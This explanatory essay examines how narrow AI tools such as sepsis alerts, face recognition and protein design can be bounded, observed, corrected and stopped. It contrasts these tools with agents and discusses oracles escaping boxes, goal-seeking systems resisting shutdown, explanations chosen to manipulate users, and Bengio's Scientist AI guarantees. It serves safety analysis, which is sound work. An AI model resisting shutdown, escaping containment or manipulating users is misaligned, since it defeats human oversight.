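# Controlling Narrow, Non-Agentic AI Tools When Deployment Is Fast

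## What narrow, non-agentic AI tools are and what controlling them means

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task, or a small family of related tasks, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, flagging hospital patients who may be getting worse, or ranking photographs by their likeness to a face. Many are also tools, meaning that they return an output, such as a score, a ranking or a design, and a person or organisation decides what to do with it. An agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal that someone gives it.

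Much of the writing on losing control of AI concerns systems far more capable and independent than narrow tools. A narrow tool is controllable to the extent that people can limit what it does, see what it does, correct it and stop its use. This depends partly on the program and partly on who holds it. A hospital can run a bad alert for years without noticing, even though nobody expects the alert to resist being turned off. Once a developer has put a protein-design program on the internet, nobody can recall the copies.

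### Four tools

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. A biologist uses the prediction to decide which experiment to run next, and a wrong prediction usually wastes some laboratory time.

A hospital sepsis alert is software that screens patients for sepsis, a runaway response to infection that can kill quickly. The software takes vital signs and test results from a patient's electronic record, calculates a risk score and notifies a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. The clinician then decides whether to examine, test or treat.

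Police face recognition compares a photograph of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop camera, with a database of known faces and returns a ranked list of likely matches. Officers then decide whether to investigate anyone on the list. The people on the list had no say in the search and may never learn of it.

A protein-design tool works on the prediction problem in reverse. A researcher specifies a shape or function, and the tool proposes amino-acid sequences that should have it. A tool that helps design a medicine might also help design a toxin, so who uses it matters a good deal.

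### Capability, generality and autonomy

People often talk as if AI systems lay on one line from weak to strong. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human general AI, separates three properties. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, which most other writers call capability. Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can handle, and autonomy is its independence of action. Aguirre draws the three as overlapping circles and puts artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in the region where all of them meet. (The initials of autonomy, generality and intelligence spell the term, and he means them to.)

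A system can have plenty of one property and little of the others. Aguirre gives an example of each in *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build in place of AGI. An auction bidding bot acts by itself but is narrow and not very capable. A small language model will respond on any subject, but it takes no actions and is not very good. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but is useless for anything else. Systems with two of the properties have wider uses and, in his view, carry more risk.

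"Narrow" describes only a tool's scope, so a narrow tool can be excellent or poor at its one task. Aguirre lists AlphaFold as narrow AI, and on the diagram it belongs near AlphaGo, high only in capability. Strong protein-design and face-recognition programs would go there too. A mediocre sepsis alert would fall outside all three circles.

AlphaGo is an awkward example, though, because it picks its own moves without anyone's approval, and elsewhere in the essay Aguirre counts Go programs among "narrow superhuman agents". So a system can be narrow without being a tool. AlphaGo is harmless because its moves affect only a Go board, a limit the three circles don't account for. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, cover it with a separate scale called efficacy, which measures how much a system can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings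 matter to people. They add a scale for goal complexity, roughly how many steps and subgoals a system can manage, and rate four systems from 0 to 5.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot, with no outside software | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with access to other software | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
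| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These are the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the language models are old. The pattern still supports Aguirre's separation of autonomy from generality. The car has the most autonomy of the four but is less general than either chatbot, and AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but is much less general.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment "mediated" when a system affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. All four tools above work this way. On the efficacy scale, a mediated system rates just one point lower than a system with the same degree of influence through direct physical action. A system with comprehensive influence over a mediated environment gets a 4, the same as the Waymo car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer their grid as a rough heuristic, so the exact number deserves little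 weight, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a tool that does nothing by itself can change many lives if enough people act on its output.

### Displaying an answer or acting on it

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote the best-known version of the distinction between tools and agents in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of advanced AI. He traced the idea to a conversation the year before, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited into a transcript. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) explains that a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, whereas the tool summarises the calculation for a user, explaining what A is, what would probably happen along the way, and which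 other actions also scored well.

His example is Google Maps. The data are the map and the traffic, the parameter is something like a short journey, and the action is a route. The software scores several routes and displays the best. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the suggestion.

A self-driving car can use the same calculation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list route planning among Waymo's subgoals, along with avoiding obstacles and obeying traffic rules. The arithmetic that ranks the routes need not change, but a wrong ranking has to be handled differently. If the best-scoring route runs through a street that closed this morning, a driver using the map sees the barrier, turns round and loses two minutes. The car has to detect the barrier with its own sensors and either work out what to do or call for remote help, and the designers must have prepared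 for this before the car set off. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw the same contrast between medical software that suggests a diagnosis for a physician to review and software that gives the treatment itself through a connected device.

Karnofsky was writing about AGI, and he thought a general system in tool mode would be far safer than an agent, though others disagreed. LessWrong, the forum where much of that dispute took place, still defines "tool AI" mainly as a kind of AGI. But the distinction between tools and agents also applies to narrow systems, and it fits a sepsis alert better than any general system. Karnofsky observed that in most software, the calculating step can be separated from whatever comes after it. This also lets an engineer build a tool into an agent later.

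The distinction between tools and agents depends on how a program connects to the world, not on how much thought a person gives its output before acting on it. One commenter on Karnofsky's text illustrated this with a joke program that works out the best route to peace on earth, reports its top-ranked action and invites the user to press Enter. The program technically meets the definition of a tool, but a user who cannot tell a good plan from a disastrous one decides very little by pressing the key.

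### Borderline cases

A recommender system, such as the software that orders a video feed, looks like a tool because it ranks items and the user chooses what to watch. But it also acts by showing those items. No employee checks the ranking first, and none could. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues point out in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems* that recommenders can take in too much data, too quickly, for people to monitor. Only the user sees the result, and the company wants to hold the user's attention. Google Maps displays a route so that the driver can judge it, whereas an addictive feed isn't meant to help the user judge what it shows. It seems fairest to call a recommender a tool from the user's side and an automated system from the company's.

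A chatbot without access to other software is an easier case. It only produces text, which has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it, so it is a tool, though hardly a narrow one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ChatGPT-3.5 on efficacy because Claude's extra software lets it operate a computer and send commands to other programs.

Some alerts set off an action automatically. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, describes fraud-detection systems in which a machine-learning model scores each transaction and fixed rules then block it, send it to a reviewer or approve it. In the paper's example, a transaction scores 0.72 where the threshold for review is 0.75, so it passes without anyone looking at it. The model has not chosen a plan or pursued a goal, and an engineer wrote the rule in advance, so the system is not an agent. But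 it also lacks the human decision that defines a tool. The model is still best seen as a tool, and the person who set the threshold as having made the decision once for every transaction below it. The same would be true of a sepsis alert that ordered antibiotics automatically, though more would be at stake in each error.

Lawyers have not agreed on what counts as agentic AI either. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviews 21 peer-reviewed works, one of which acknowledges that no clear legal definition of agentic AI existed at the end of 2025. Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, gives a working definition but says there is no consensus on what an agent is.

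Agents are hard to define in law partly because computer science offers too many definitions, seven of which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook defines an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which would arguably include a thermostat or a bedside monitor with a buzzer. Shavit and colleagues, writing in 2023, reserve the related term "agentic" for systems whose actions consistently serve goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. This excludes the thermostat, but a court would have to decide how long "extended" is. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so the law would have to set a threshold for how much is enough. The same model may be a tool in one product and an agent in another, so its classification can change even if the model doesn't. Kasirzadeh and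 Gabriel also ask when one agent becomes a different agent, but leave the question open.

Lawyers also use an older meaning of "agent". In the common law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and can bind that person. Raji and Bashir found several legal scholars working from this meaning, mainly concerned with who is liable for harm. That question can arise whether or not a system plans its own steps. The gap in the law is less serious for narrow tools than it sounds, because a rule about diagnosing patients or identifying suspects can apply to the software that does it without anyone settling whether the software is an agent.

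### Bounding, observing, correcting and stopping

The ISO/IEC (2024) specification on the controllability of automated AI systems covers how observable a system's state is, how control passes between the system and a person, what the handover requires, how to handle uncertainty during it, and how to verify all this. Handovers matter a great deal when a machine is driving, but a tool is never in control, so controlling it requires only four simpler abilities.

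Bounding a system means limiting what it can do and knowing how often it fails within those limits. Narrowness provides much of the limit, since a sepsis alert can only return a score and a notification, but the failure rate has to be established separately. The Keep The Future Human chapter says that a guarantee for an autonomous system should consist of a probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that number, a demanding standard that is also useful for tools. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof will one day supply such guarantees for complex programs, and says that it already can for short programs and simple properties. An off switch is one such property, but accuracy in detecting sepsis has to be measured because it depends on the patients as well as the code.

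Observing a system means being able to find out what it did and what resulted. Solozobov says that a record of what the system did should include, for each decision, the data available at the time, the model version, the features computed from the data, the thresholds and the outcome. If the threshold is missing from the record of that 0.72 transaction, investigators cannot tell whether the score was wrong or the threshold was badly set. Finding out what resulted from a decision is often harder, because the correct answer may not be known until months later, if ever. Police who search a face database and get a list that omits the culprit may close the case without learning that the software missed him.

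Correcting can mean overriding a single output, as when a doctor disregards a false alarm, or changing the system, by adjusting its threshold or retraining the model. Usually only the developer or the organisation using the tool can change the system, and that change has to reach every copy in use.

A developer can easily stop a program that runs on its own servers. If the program runs on a hospital's computers, the hospital has to agree to stop it, and its staff need something to use instead. If people the developer doesn't know have downloaded the program, no one can stop it. Stopping a tool also doesn't undo what people have already done with its output, such as arresting someone or making a protein.

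### The system, its use and its spread

Controlling a system is different from controlling what people do with it. When Aguirre calls AlphaGo "very controllable", he means the system. A face-recognition program can be controllable in the same way, with a fixed form of output, a complete log and a working off switch, even while a police force runs blurred images through it or searches for people who attended a protest. Control of use concerns who runs a tool, on whom, for what purpose, and what they do with the result. Control of spread concerns how many copies exist and who has them. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. A chainsaw has no will of its own and stops when its owner releases the trigger, but that doesn't help if the owner is careless or malicious.

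Spread can also undo controls that a developer has built into a system. According to the same chapter, when developers release powerful systems for general use and modification, other people can probably remove the safety measures. For example, a developer can block a protein-design program from working on known toxins for as long as the developer runs it. If the developer releases the program with open weights, meaning that its trained parameters are published, someone else could remove that block.

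The four tools pose different governance problems. AlphaFold raises comparatively few concerns, either as a system or in ordinary use. A sepsis alert has known users in a known building, and the concern is whether it works and whether anyone would notice if it stopped working. Face recognition may work well and still do harm because of what a police force uses it for. The main concern with protein design tools is that they will spread.

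People can control a tool at five points in its life. In testing, a developer or regulator measures what the tool does before anyone relies on it. Access control determines who may run it. In review, a person examines an output before acting on it. In monitoring, the organisation that uses the tool keeps checking its performance on real cases. Withdrawal means taking a faulty tool out of use, or correcting it and putting it back. A hospital that skipped proper testing of its sepsis alert can still test it later, but a developer who has published a program's weights can no longer control who has them.

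## Why tools might be easier to control than agents, and the objections

Testing, access control, review, monitoring and withdrawal all work best on a system that doesn't resist them. A capable agent might resist them, because staying switched on and gaining power usually help a system achieve its final goal, whatever that goal is, and a good enough planner will tend to find steps towards both. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long line of theoretical work on this point.

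### The case for tools

A tool without a goal has nothing to protect. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* argued that Google Maps has no incentive to trick a driver, because no single quantity determines everything it does. If it misinterprets a request and puts the wrong route first, that is an ordinary error.

A narrow tool also has fewer ways to go wrong. Roman Yampolskiy, a University of Louisville professor who believes that nobody could control a superintelligent system, made this argument at a forum in Seoul in September 2026. He said that a narrow system usually fails within its limited task, while a general agent works across many areas and can fail in many more ways (Viet Nam News, 2026). Developers may know roughly what could go wrong with such an agent, but not exactly how. He gave protein folding as an example of what a narrow system can achieve.

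Tools may also be easier to control because a person reads their output before acting on it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, illustrates the difference with prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a language model will process. If the model only chats, the attack may produce a misleading answer. If the model can operate other software, the same attack can make it run code or leak data. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "action amplification", because a small reasoning error turns into an external action rather than just a wrong sentence. It cautions that the findings so far do not establish how common this is in real deployments.

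A sepsis alert has all three advantages, whereas a chatbot without outside software lacks the narrowness and AlphaGo lacks the person.

The engineer Eric Drexler extended the case from single tools to collections of them in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could become superhuman in every area as a set of services that each do a bounded task, including the task of developing new services. AI would improve as people automated AI research piece by piece, so no single system would have to rewrite itself or hold all the abilities. The weak point is whatever joins the services together, because a program that decides which services to call, and in what order, may itself be an agent. Aguirre has a similar plan in the Keep The Future Human chapter. He would combine AI components with ordinary software so that only the whole is both general and highly capable, and he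 would require that people can monitor and understand how the parts work together.

Aguirre calls tools "(probably, in principle) manageable", and when he asks whether people can manage them, he answers with "a clear...maybe". Tools would have to stay comparable in power to the most advanced systems of 2025, and institutions would need some coordination and the will to manage them. Even then, he expects trouble from easier access to dangerous skills, machines that impersonate people, lost jobs and personalised persuasion.

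Yampolskiy is more relaxed about narrow tools. When a person chooses to use one and it doesn't harm others, he wants "as little regulation of that as possible." Of the four tools in the previous section, AlphaFold fits this description. But patients don't choose the hospital's sepsis software, and suspects don't choose the police's face recognition, so his rule doesn't settle most of the cases that regulators argue about.

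### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on general tools

Karnofsky wanted a general system to have the advantages of Google Maps. He suspected, but was not highly confident, that calculating and acting can be separated in any intelligence, as they can in most software. If so, programmers could leave out the instruction to act.

Karnofsky also answered some objections in advance. Many people expected AGI to come from a program rewriting its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He replied that engineers could put a tool through a set number of rounds of improvement and get a better tool. Others worried that a tool would gather data in dangerous ways. He replied that a tool works with the data it is given, and can recommend collecting more. A third objection was that people might build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. (The writer Gwern Branwen later made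 an economic version of this argument.) Karnofsky thought the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents, and he doubted that anyone reckless enough to launch one would bother with a theory of safe goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, replied a month later. According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he listed several ways a tool would raise similar specification and safety problems, and added that few leading AGI thinkers had proposed one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), he examines Karnofsky's pseudocode for a general version of Google Maps. The pseudocode ends by reporting the action with the best score.

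Yudkowsky argues that even to report its results, the program would have to model both the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs will match reality, and pick an explanation on that basis. Suppose a health minister asks for the best plan to cut deaths from infection, and the plan has thousands of side effects. The minister can't read about them all, so the program has to select which ones to report. If it selects whatever will leave the minister with the most accurate picture, it is choosing among actions by their predicted effect on a person, much as an agent would. A small mistake in the scoring, such as counting the minister's confidence instead of accuracy, would make the program choose explanations that persuade the minister rather than inform them.

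Google Maps can draw a route without any model of what the driver believes, because its programmers decided the form of the display beforehand. Many other useful tools work the same way. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a tool whose output nobody can take in without help, but weak when the whole output fits on a screen.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) goes further and counts a question-answering language model that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text, though one with less control over that world. This definition would cover a sepsis alert, just as the textbook definition arguably covers thermostats, and it obscures a difference that matters for control. Every output that anyone reads has effects, but a tool becomes worrying when something in the program or its training picks outputs because of those effects.

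### Oracles and boxes

Writers on AI risk had already discussed a similar idea, oracles, which are systems that only answer questions. Karnofsky rejected the comparison because the oracles in the discussions he had seen were usually agents with their own goals that people hoped to confine, whereas his tool had no goals.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a prominent critic of relying on oracles, but his 2012 paper with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argues that they may be safer than other kinds of AGI, as *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports. The same paper also holds that isolation guarantees little if the oracle is misaligned with its users, according to *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026). An oracle can affect the world only through its user, as Sarma and Hay (2017) point out in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, but isolation doesn't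 stop a user from acting on a misleading answer. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added that the search for an answer could itself be dangerous, since a powerful enough search may find a plan that meets the request in a way nobody intended.

Most of this assumes a very capable oracle. *AGI Safety Literature Review* suggests that a highly intelligent system might well escape its box, but that boxing may still be useful for more limited ones. Sarma and Hay study these limited systems, which they call domain-specific oracles, using software that does algebra as their main example. Such a program has no aims that could conflict with anyone's, but it can have bugs, and they warn that a larger AI system might exploit flaws in an oracle to manipulate the person using it.

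Even a perfectly honest oracle poses other difficulties. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* notes that a prediction can change the outcome it is about, and that access to a good oracle gives people power, so it matters who has that access.

### Plans that include the planner

Armstrong later argued separately, in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), that for almost any goal a user gives a planning tool, the best plan will involve turning the tool into an agent with that goal. The best plan makes the most effective use of the user's means, which include money, energy, social influence and the tool itself, possibly the most capable thing the user owns. The plan need not be explicit about this. It could be a complicated scheme that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or it could have the user consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

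One reader replied that people can give a tool a finite task and tell it to stop. This limits how long the tool runs but, as someone pointed out in another reply, it doesn't limit what the suggested plan contains. Someone else observed that asking Google Maps for directions to Tunbridge Wells doesn't produce a route to Timbuktu. A defender of the argument conceded that the argument was certain only in a toy case, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer.

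The word "want" in the title is misleading, because the argument doesn't require the tool to have a motive. It requires only a search wide enough to include the tool itself among the available means. A chatbot asked how to clear a backlog of invoices could suggest connecting the chatbot to the accounts software simply because that would help. A sepsis alert cannot give such advice because it can only output scores.

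### Which objections reach a narrow tool

Each objection depends on something that the system has to be able to do, and a narrow system can often do none of it.

| Objection | What it requires | Sepsis alert | Video recommender | Very general planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations may manipulate the user | Choosing outputs by their effect on the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Isolation gives little protection | Aims that conflict with the user's | No | In part, through the company's aims | Possibly |
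| The best plan uses the tool as an agent | A search over plans that include the tool | No | No | Yes |
| Predictions change outcomes | Users who act on the output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sepsis alert can change the outcome it predicts, which makes its accuracy harder to measure. If a nurse responds to an alarm by treating a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, a correct alarm can look like a false one. But this doesn't make the alert any harder to switch off.

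The recommender is more troubling. It does one narrow task and has no plans, but developers who train it on clicks and viewing time reward it for its effects on the user. Yudkowsky's general explainer is alarming for the same reason. Aguirre expects addictive feeds to develop into AI-generated content tailored to one person's compulsions. Narrowness limits the damage a recommender can do, but it doesn't stop the training from favouring manipulation.

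### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and several colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI that starts from the same diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues suspect in their 2026 paper that two standard ways of training language models can give a model goals that nobody wrote into it. Developers train the model to imitate human writing, which reflects human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that human evaluators prefer, which favours answers for their effect on the evaluator.

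Bengio and colleagues' alternative is a program called the Predictor, which estimates how likely a statement is to be true. It can predict what agents will do, including lying and scheming, without being an agent itself. They want to train the system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences, whereas earlier work on oracles mostly tried to contain a superintelligence after it was built.

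Their paper of July 2026 gives a semi-formal argument that this would work. The argument begins with the training data, in which software labels every record either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a claim that somebody made. In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s². The record contains only the fact that the society said so in 2025, and the Predictor has to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. Similarly, a sentence in which a character begs to stay alive becomes evidence about its writer rather than a pattern to imitate.

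Training then aims at a Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement deserves after one combines some starting assumptions with all the evidence. For a statement y in a context x, the target is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where P_0 is the prior, a broad set of starting assumptions that might, for example, favour simpler causal explanations, and D_n is a fixed set of n records. Training tries to reduce a penalty, J, which is zero if the Predictor agrees with P_n on every question and positive otherwise. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest, meaning that its answers depend on the assumptions, the data and the model, and not on what will happen after people hear them. An honest answer can still be wrong.

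### Why effects never count as reward

Under the ban on rewarding effects, nothing in the penalty, the procedure for updating the model or the choice between saved versions may depend on the consequences of releasing an answer. For example, a program's published forecasts of share prices might move the market. If its developers kept whichever version proved most accurate after release, they would favour versions whose forecasts came true because traders believed them. Repeated often enough, this could produce a program that steers the market, even though the developers selected only for accuracy. The ban allows them to add the outcomes to the data for a later training run, but not to use them to choose between versions.

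The Predictor can still answer questions about its own effects. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* had noticed that Karnofsky's pseudocode was ambiguous on this point, since it could predict what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program recommends it. Bengio and colleagues treat the release of an answer as an outside intervention, written "do". A forecast q is consistent if it stays correct once people know it:

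q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate. A self-fulfilling forecast can have several consistent values. For example, a bank might survive if it is forecast to survive and fail otherwise. Separate software, called the scaffold, then picks one of these values using explicit criteria that people can audit.

The paper makes the ban precise with a symmetry. Swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely should leave training unchanged, because a process that doesn't favor any outcome would treat them the same way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the target P_n has this symmetry. In their toy example, a counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast shifts the odds. A Predictor with the symmetry can push the counter up at +5 only if it pushes it down equally hard at −5, so it cannot drive the counter towards +10 from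 everywhere on the line. It could still drive the counter towards zero, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't prevent all steering.

### The bound and its assumptions

Before the scaffold releases an answer, it runs a guardrail check in which the Predictor estimates how much the release would raise the log-odds (a logarithmic measure of probability) of some harmful event H, compared with saying nothing. If the increase reaches a threshold, the scaffold withholds the answer. People have to define H, which Bengio and colleagues admit is very difficult to do well.

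A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount despite the guardrail, as judged by P_n. The main theorem says that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into bands by their penalty J. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. With invented figures of one in a billion for R_shell and a thousand for C_bad, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. Assuming C_bad exists, the proof takes a few lines of algebra. Showing that both numbers are small is harder, and the paper offers only informal arguments for it.

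Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to err in the dangerous direction 10,000 times. If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in trained models tend to share causes, so a Predictor that had never learned to recognise slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors. The appendix describes a similar problem, in which dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors line up with directions in which J barely changes.

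C_bad should be small because no training signal points towards the dangerous Predictors. This is plausible, but nobody can yet calculate C_bad or R_shell. Experiments could refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but they could not confirm it by themselves.

The argument also assumes that the ideal posterior, used behind the guardrail, is safe. This isn't automatic, because many acceptable answers could be harmful in combination. It further assumes that nobody chose the data so as to cause harm and that the labelling software works, though the paper specifies only what that software must do, not how. A developer couldn't get the guarantee by converting an existing chatbot, because the design doesn't start from a pre-trained language model. Readers who doubt that C_bad is small can fall back on a weaker result, that with enough computing the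 Predictor approaches P_n and becomes as safe as P_n is, but this result doesn't cover the Predictors produced earlier in training. For now, the paper is most useful as a design rule that engineers can partly check in their own training code.

Many narrow predictors already satisfy the rule about reward, though nobody planned it. A sepsis model fitted to old patient records is not rewarded for what nurses do in response to its alarms. A hospital might have a good reason to break the rule, such as keeping whichever version of the model saves more lives, and this would carry little risk because the output is only a score. A feed that learns from clicks breaks the rule routinely, because it is rewarded for how users respond to what it shows them.

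Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor inside an agent. A simple program could list possible actions, ask the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, carry out the best one and repeat. The Predictor's estimates would be as honest as before, but the whole system would now pursue a goal. Tallinn made a similar point to Karnofsky in their 2011 conversation, and Karnofsky agreed that a simple loop would probably be enough. Bengio and colleagues hope to combine the Predictor with an agent themselves, using it to vet the actions of an agent that nobody fully trusts. They leave the question of whether such a combination is safe to later work.

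### Misuse, repeated errors and dependence

Even if a developer can show that a tool has no hidden aims, the tool will still give accurate answers to people with bad intentions. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse from their guarantee. Aguirre gives the example of someone who wants to make a new chemical weapon. Today that person would need money and a willing team of chemists, but they might get the same help from a capable tool without having to persuade anyone. Biological design tools raise the same problem. If anything, a tool's lack of goals makes the problem slightly worse, since a human chemist might refuse or call the police.

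The guarantee also excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, which probably account for most of the harm that narrow tools do. Yampolskiy is right that a narrow tool fails within a limited task, but hundreds of places may be using the tool for that task at once. Suppose a hospital treats 500 sepsis patients a year, and a flaw in its alert software delays treatment for one in a hundred of them. The staff could put those five delays down to chance. If 400 similar hospitals use the same software, the same flaw delays treatment for 2,000 patients a year. Different doctors make different mistakes, and a colleague may catch some of them, but every copy of a program repeats the same mistakes.

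Institutions also change once they have a tool. Reviewers may stop checking its output, and managers may plan around it. Suppose a hospital with a good sepsis alert cuts the number of nurses who check on patients at night. The hospital can still turn the alert off, but doing so would put patients at risk until it hired the nurses back. The formal argument assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that a separate analysis is needed for settings where silence is risky, as it now is in this hospital.

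## Testing and approving a tool before release

A hospital can measure how often a sepsis alert is wrong before any nurse relies on it. The input always consists of entries from a patient's record. The developer has stated the tool's intended use, meaning its task, users and setting, such as warning clinicians about adults in hospital. Each patient either develops sepsis or doesn't, so a tester can run the software on thousands of patients' records and count the mistakes.

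### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom a tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, the measure a nurse notices on the ward, is the share of the tool's alarms that are correct.

Suppose 2% of a hospital's 10,000 patients are ill, and the tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 160 of the 200 ill patients and misses 40. It also flags 10% of the 9,800 others, which makes 980 false alarms. Only 160 of the 1,140 alarms are right, or about 14%. The tool isn't especially bad. Patients without the illness outnumber the ill by 49 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alarms. In general,

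positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the prevalence, the share of patients who are ill.

Prevalence varies a lot between hospitals, even within one organisation. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) studied nine hospitals run by Mass General Brigham in the northeastern US. Sepsis occurred in 0.9% of visits to the critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural ones), 3.9% of visits to the academic hospitals and 10% of admissions through an emergency department. The same imaginary tool would perform very differently in these groups.

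| Patients | Ill, per 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical access hospitals | 90 | 72 | 991 | 7% |
| The example above | 200 | 160 | 980 | 14% |
| Academic hospitals | 390 | 312 | 961 | 25% |
| Admitted through an emergency department | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |

Sensitivity and specificity, which the table holds fixed, also change with real patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), tested a sepsis model at three hospitals around Boston. Its alarms were right 13.7% of the time for patients over 69 and 22.9% of the time for those under 34, even though sepsis was ten times as common in the older group. The formula alone would have predicted more reliable alarms for the older patients. Specificity was 99.2% in the younger group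 but only 67.8% in the older one, probably because many older patients have abnormal readings for other reasons. A hospital therefore has to measure the tool's accuracy on its own patients, because putting its own prevalence into the formula with the developer's figures can give the wrong answer.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that predicts sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. MedCity News (2021) reported that there was little published evidence of the model's accuracy until researchers at the University of Michigan tested it. Those researchers, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospitalisations.

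Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUROC is different from the share of patients classified correctly, which is how MedCity News described the 63% figure. A program that never raised an alarm would have classified 93% of these hospitalisations correctly.

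Dutta and colleagues recount that, at an alert threshold of 6, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Of every 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 involved sepsis. The model caught 23 of these cases, missed 47, and raised alerts for nearly 200 patients, most of whom didn't have sepsis.

Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed so widely partly because they measured different things. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also counted antibiotics among its inputs, so a high score could reflect a doctor's existing suspicion of an infection. An alert that comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can count as a correct prediction,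 but it is of no use to the doctor. The Michigan team discarded scores from after a clinician had intervened. A later study of the same model, which Dutta and colleagues describe, found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when only predictions from before treatment counted.

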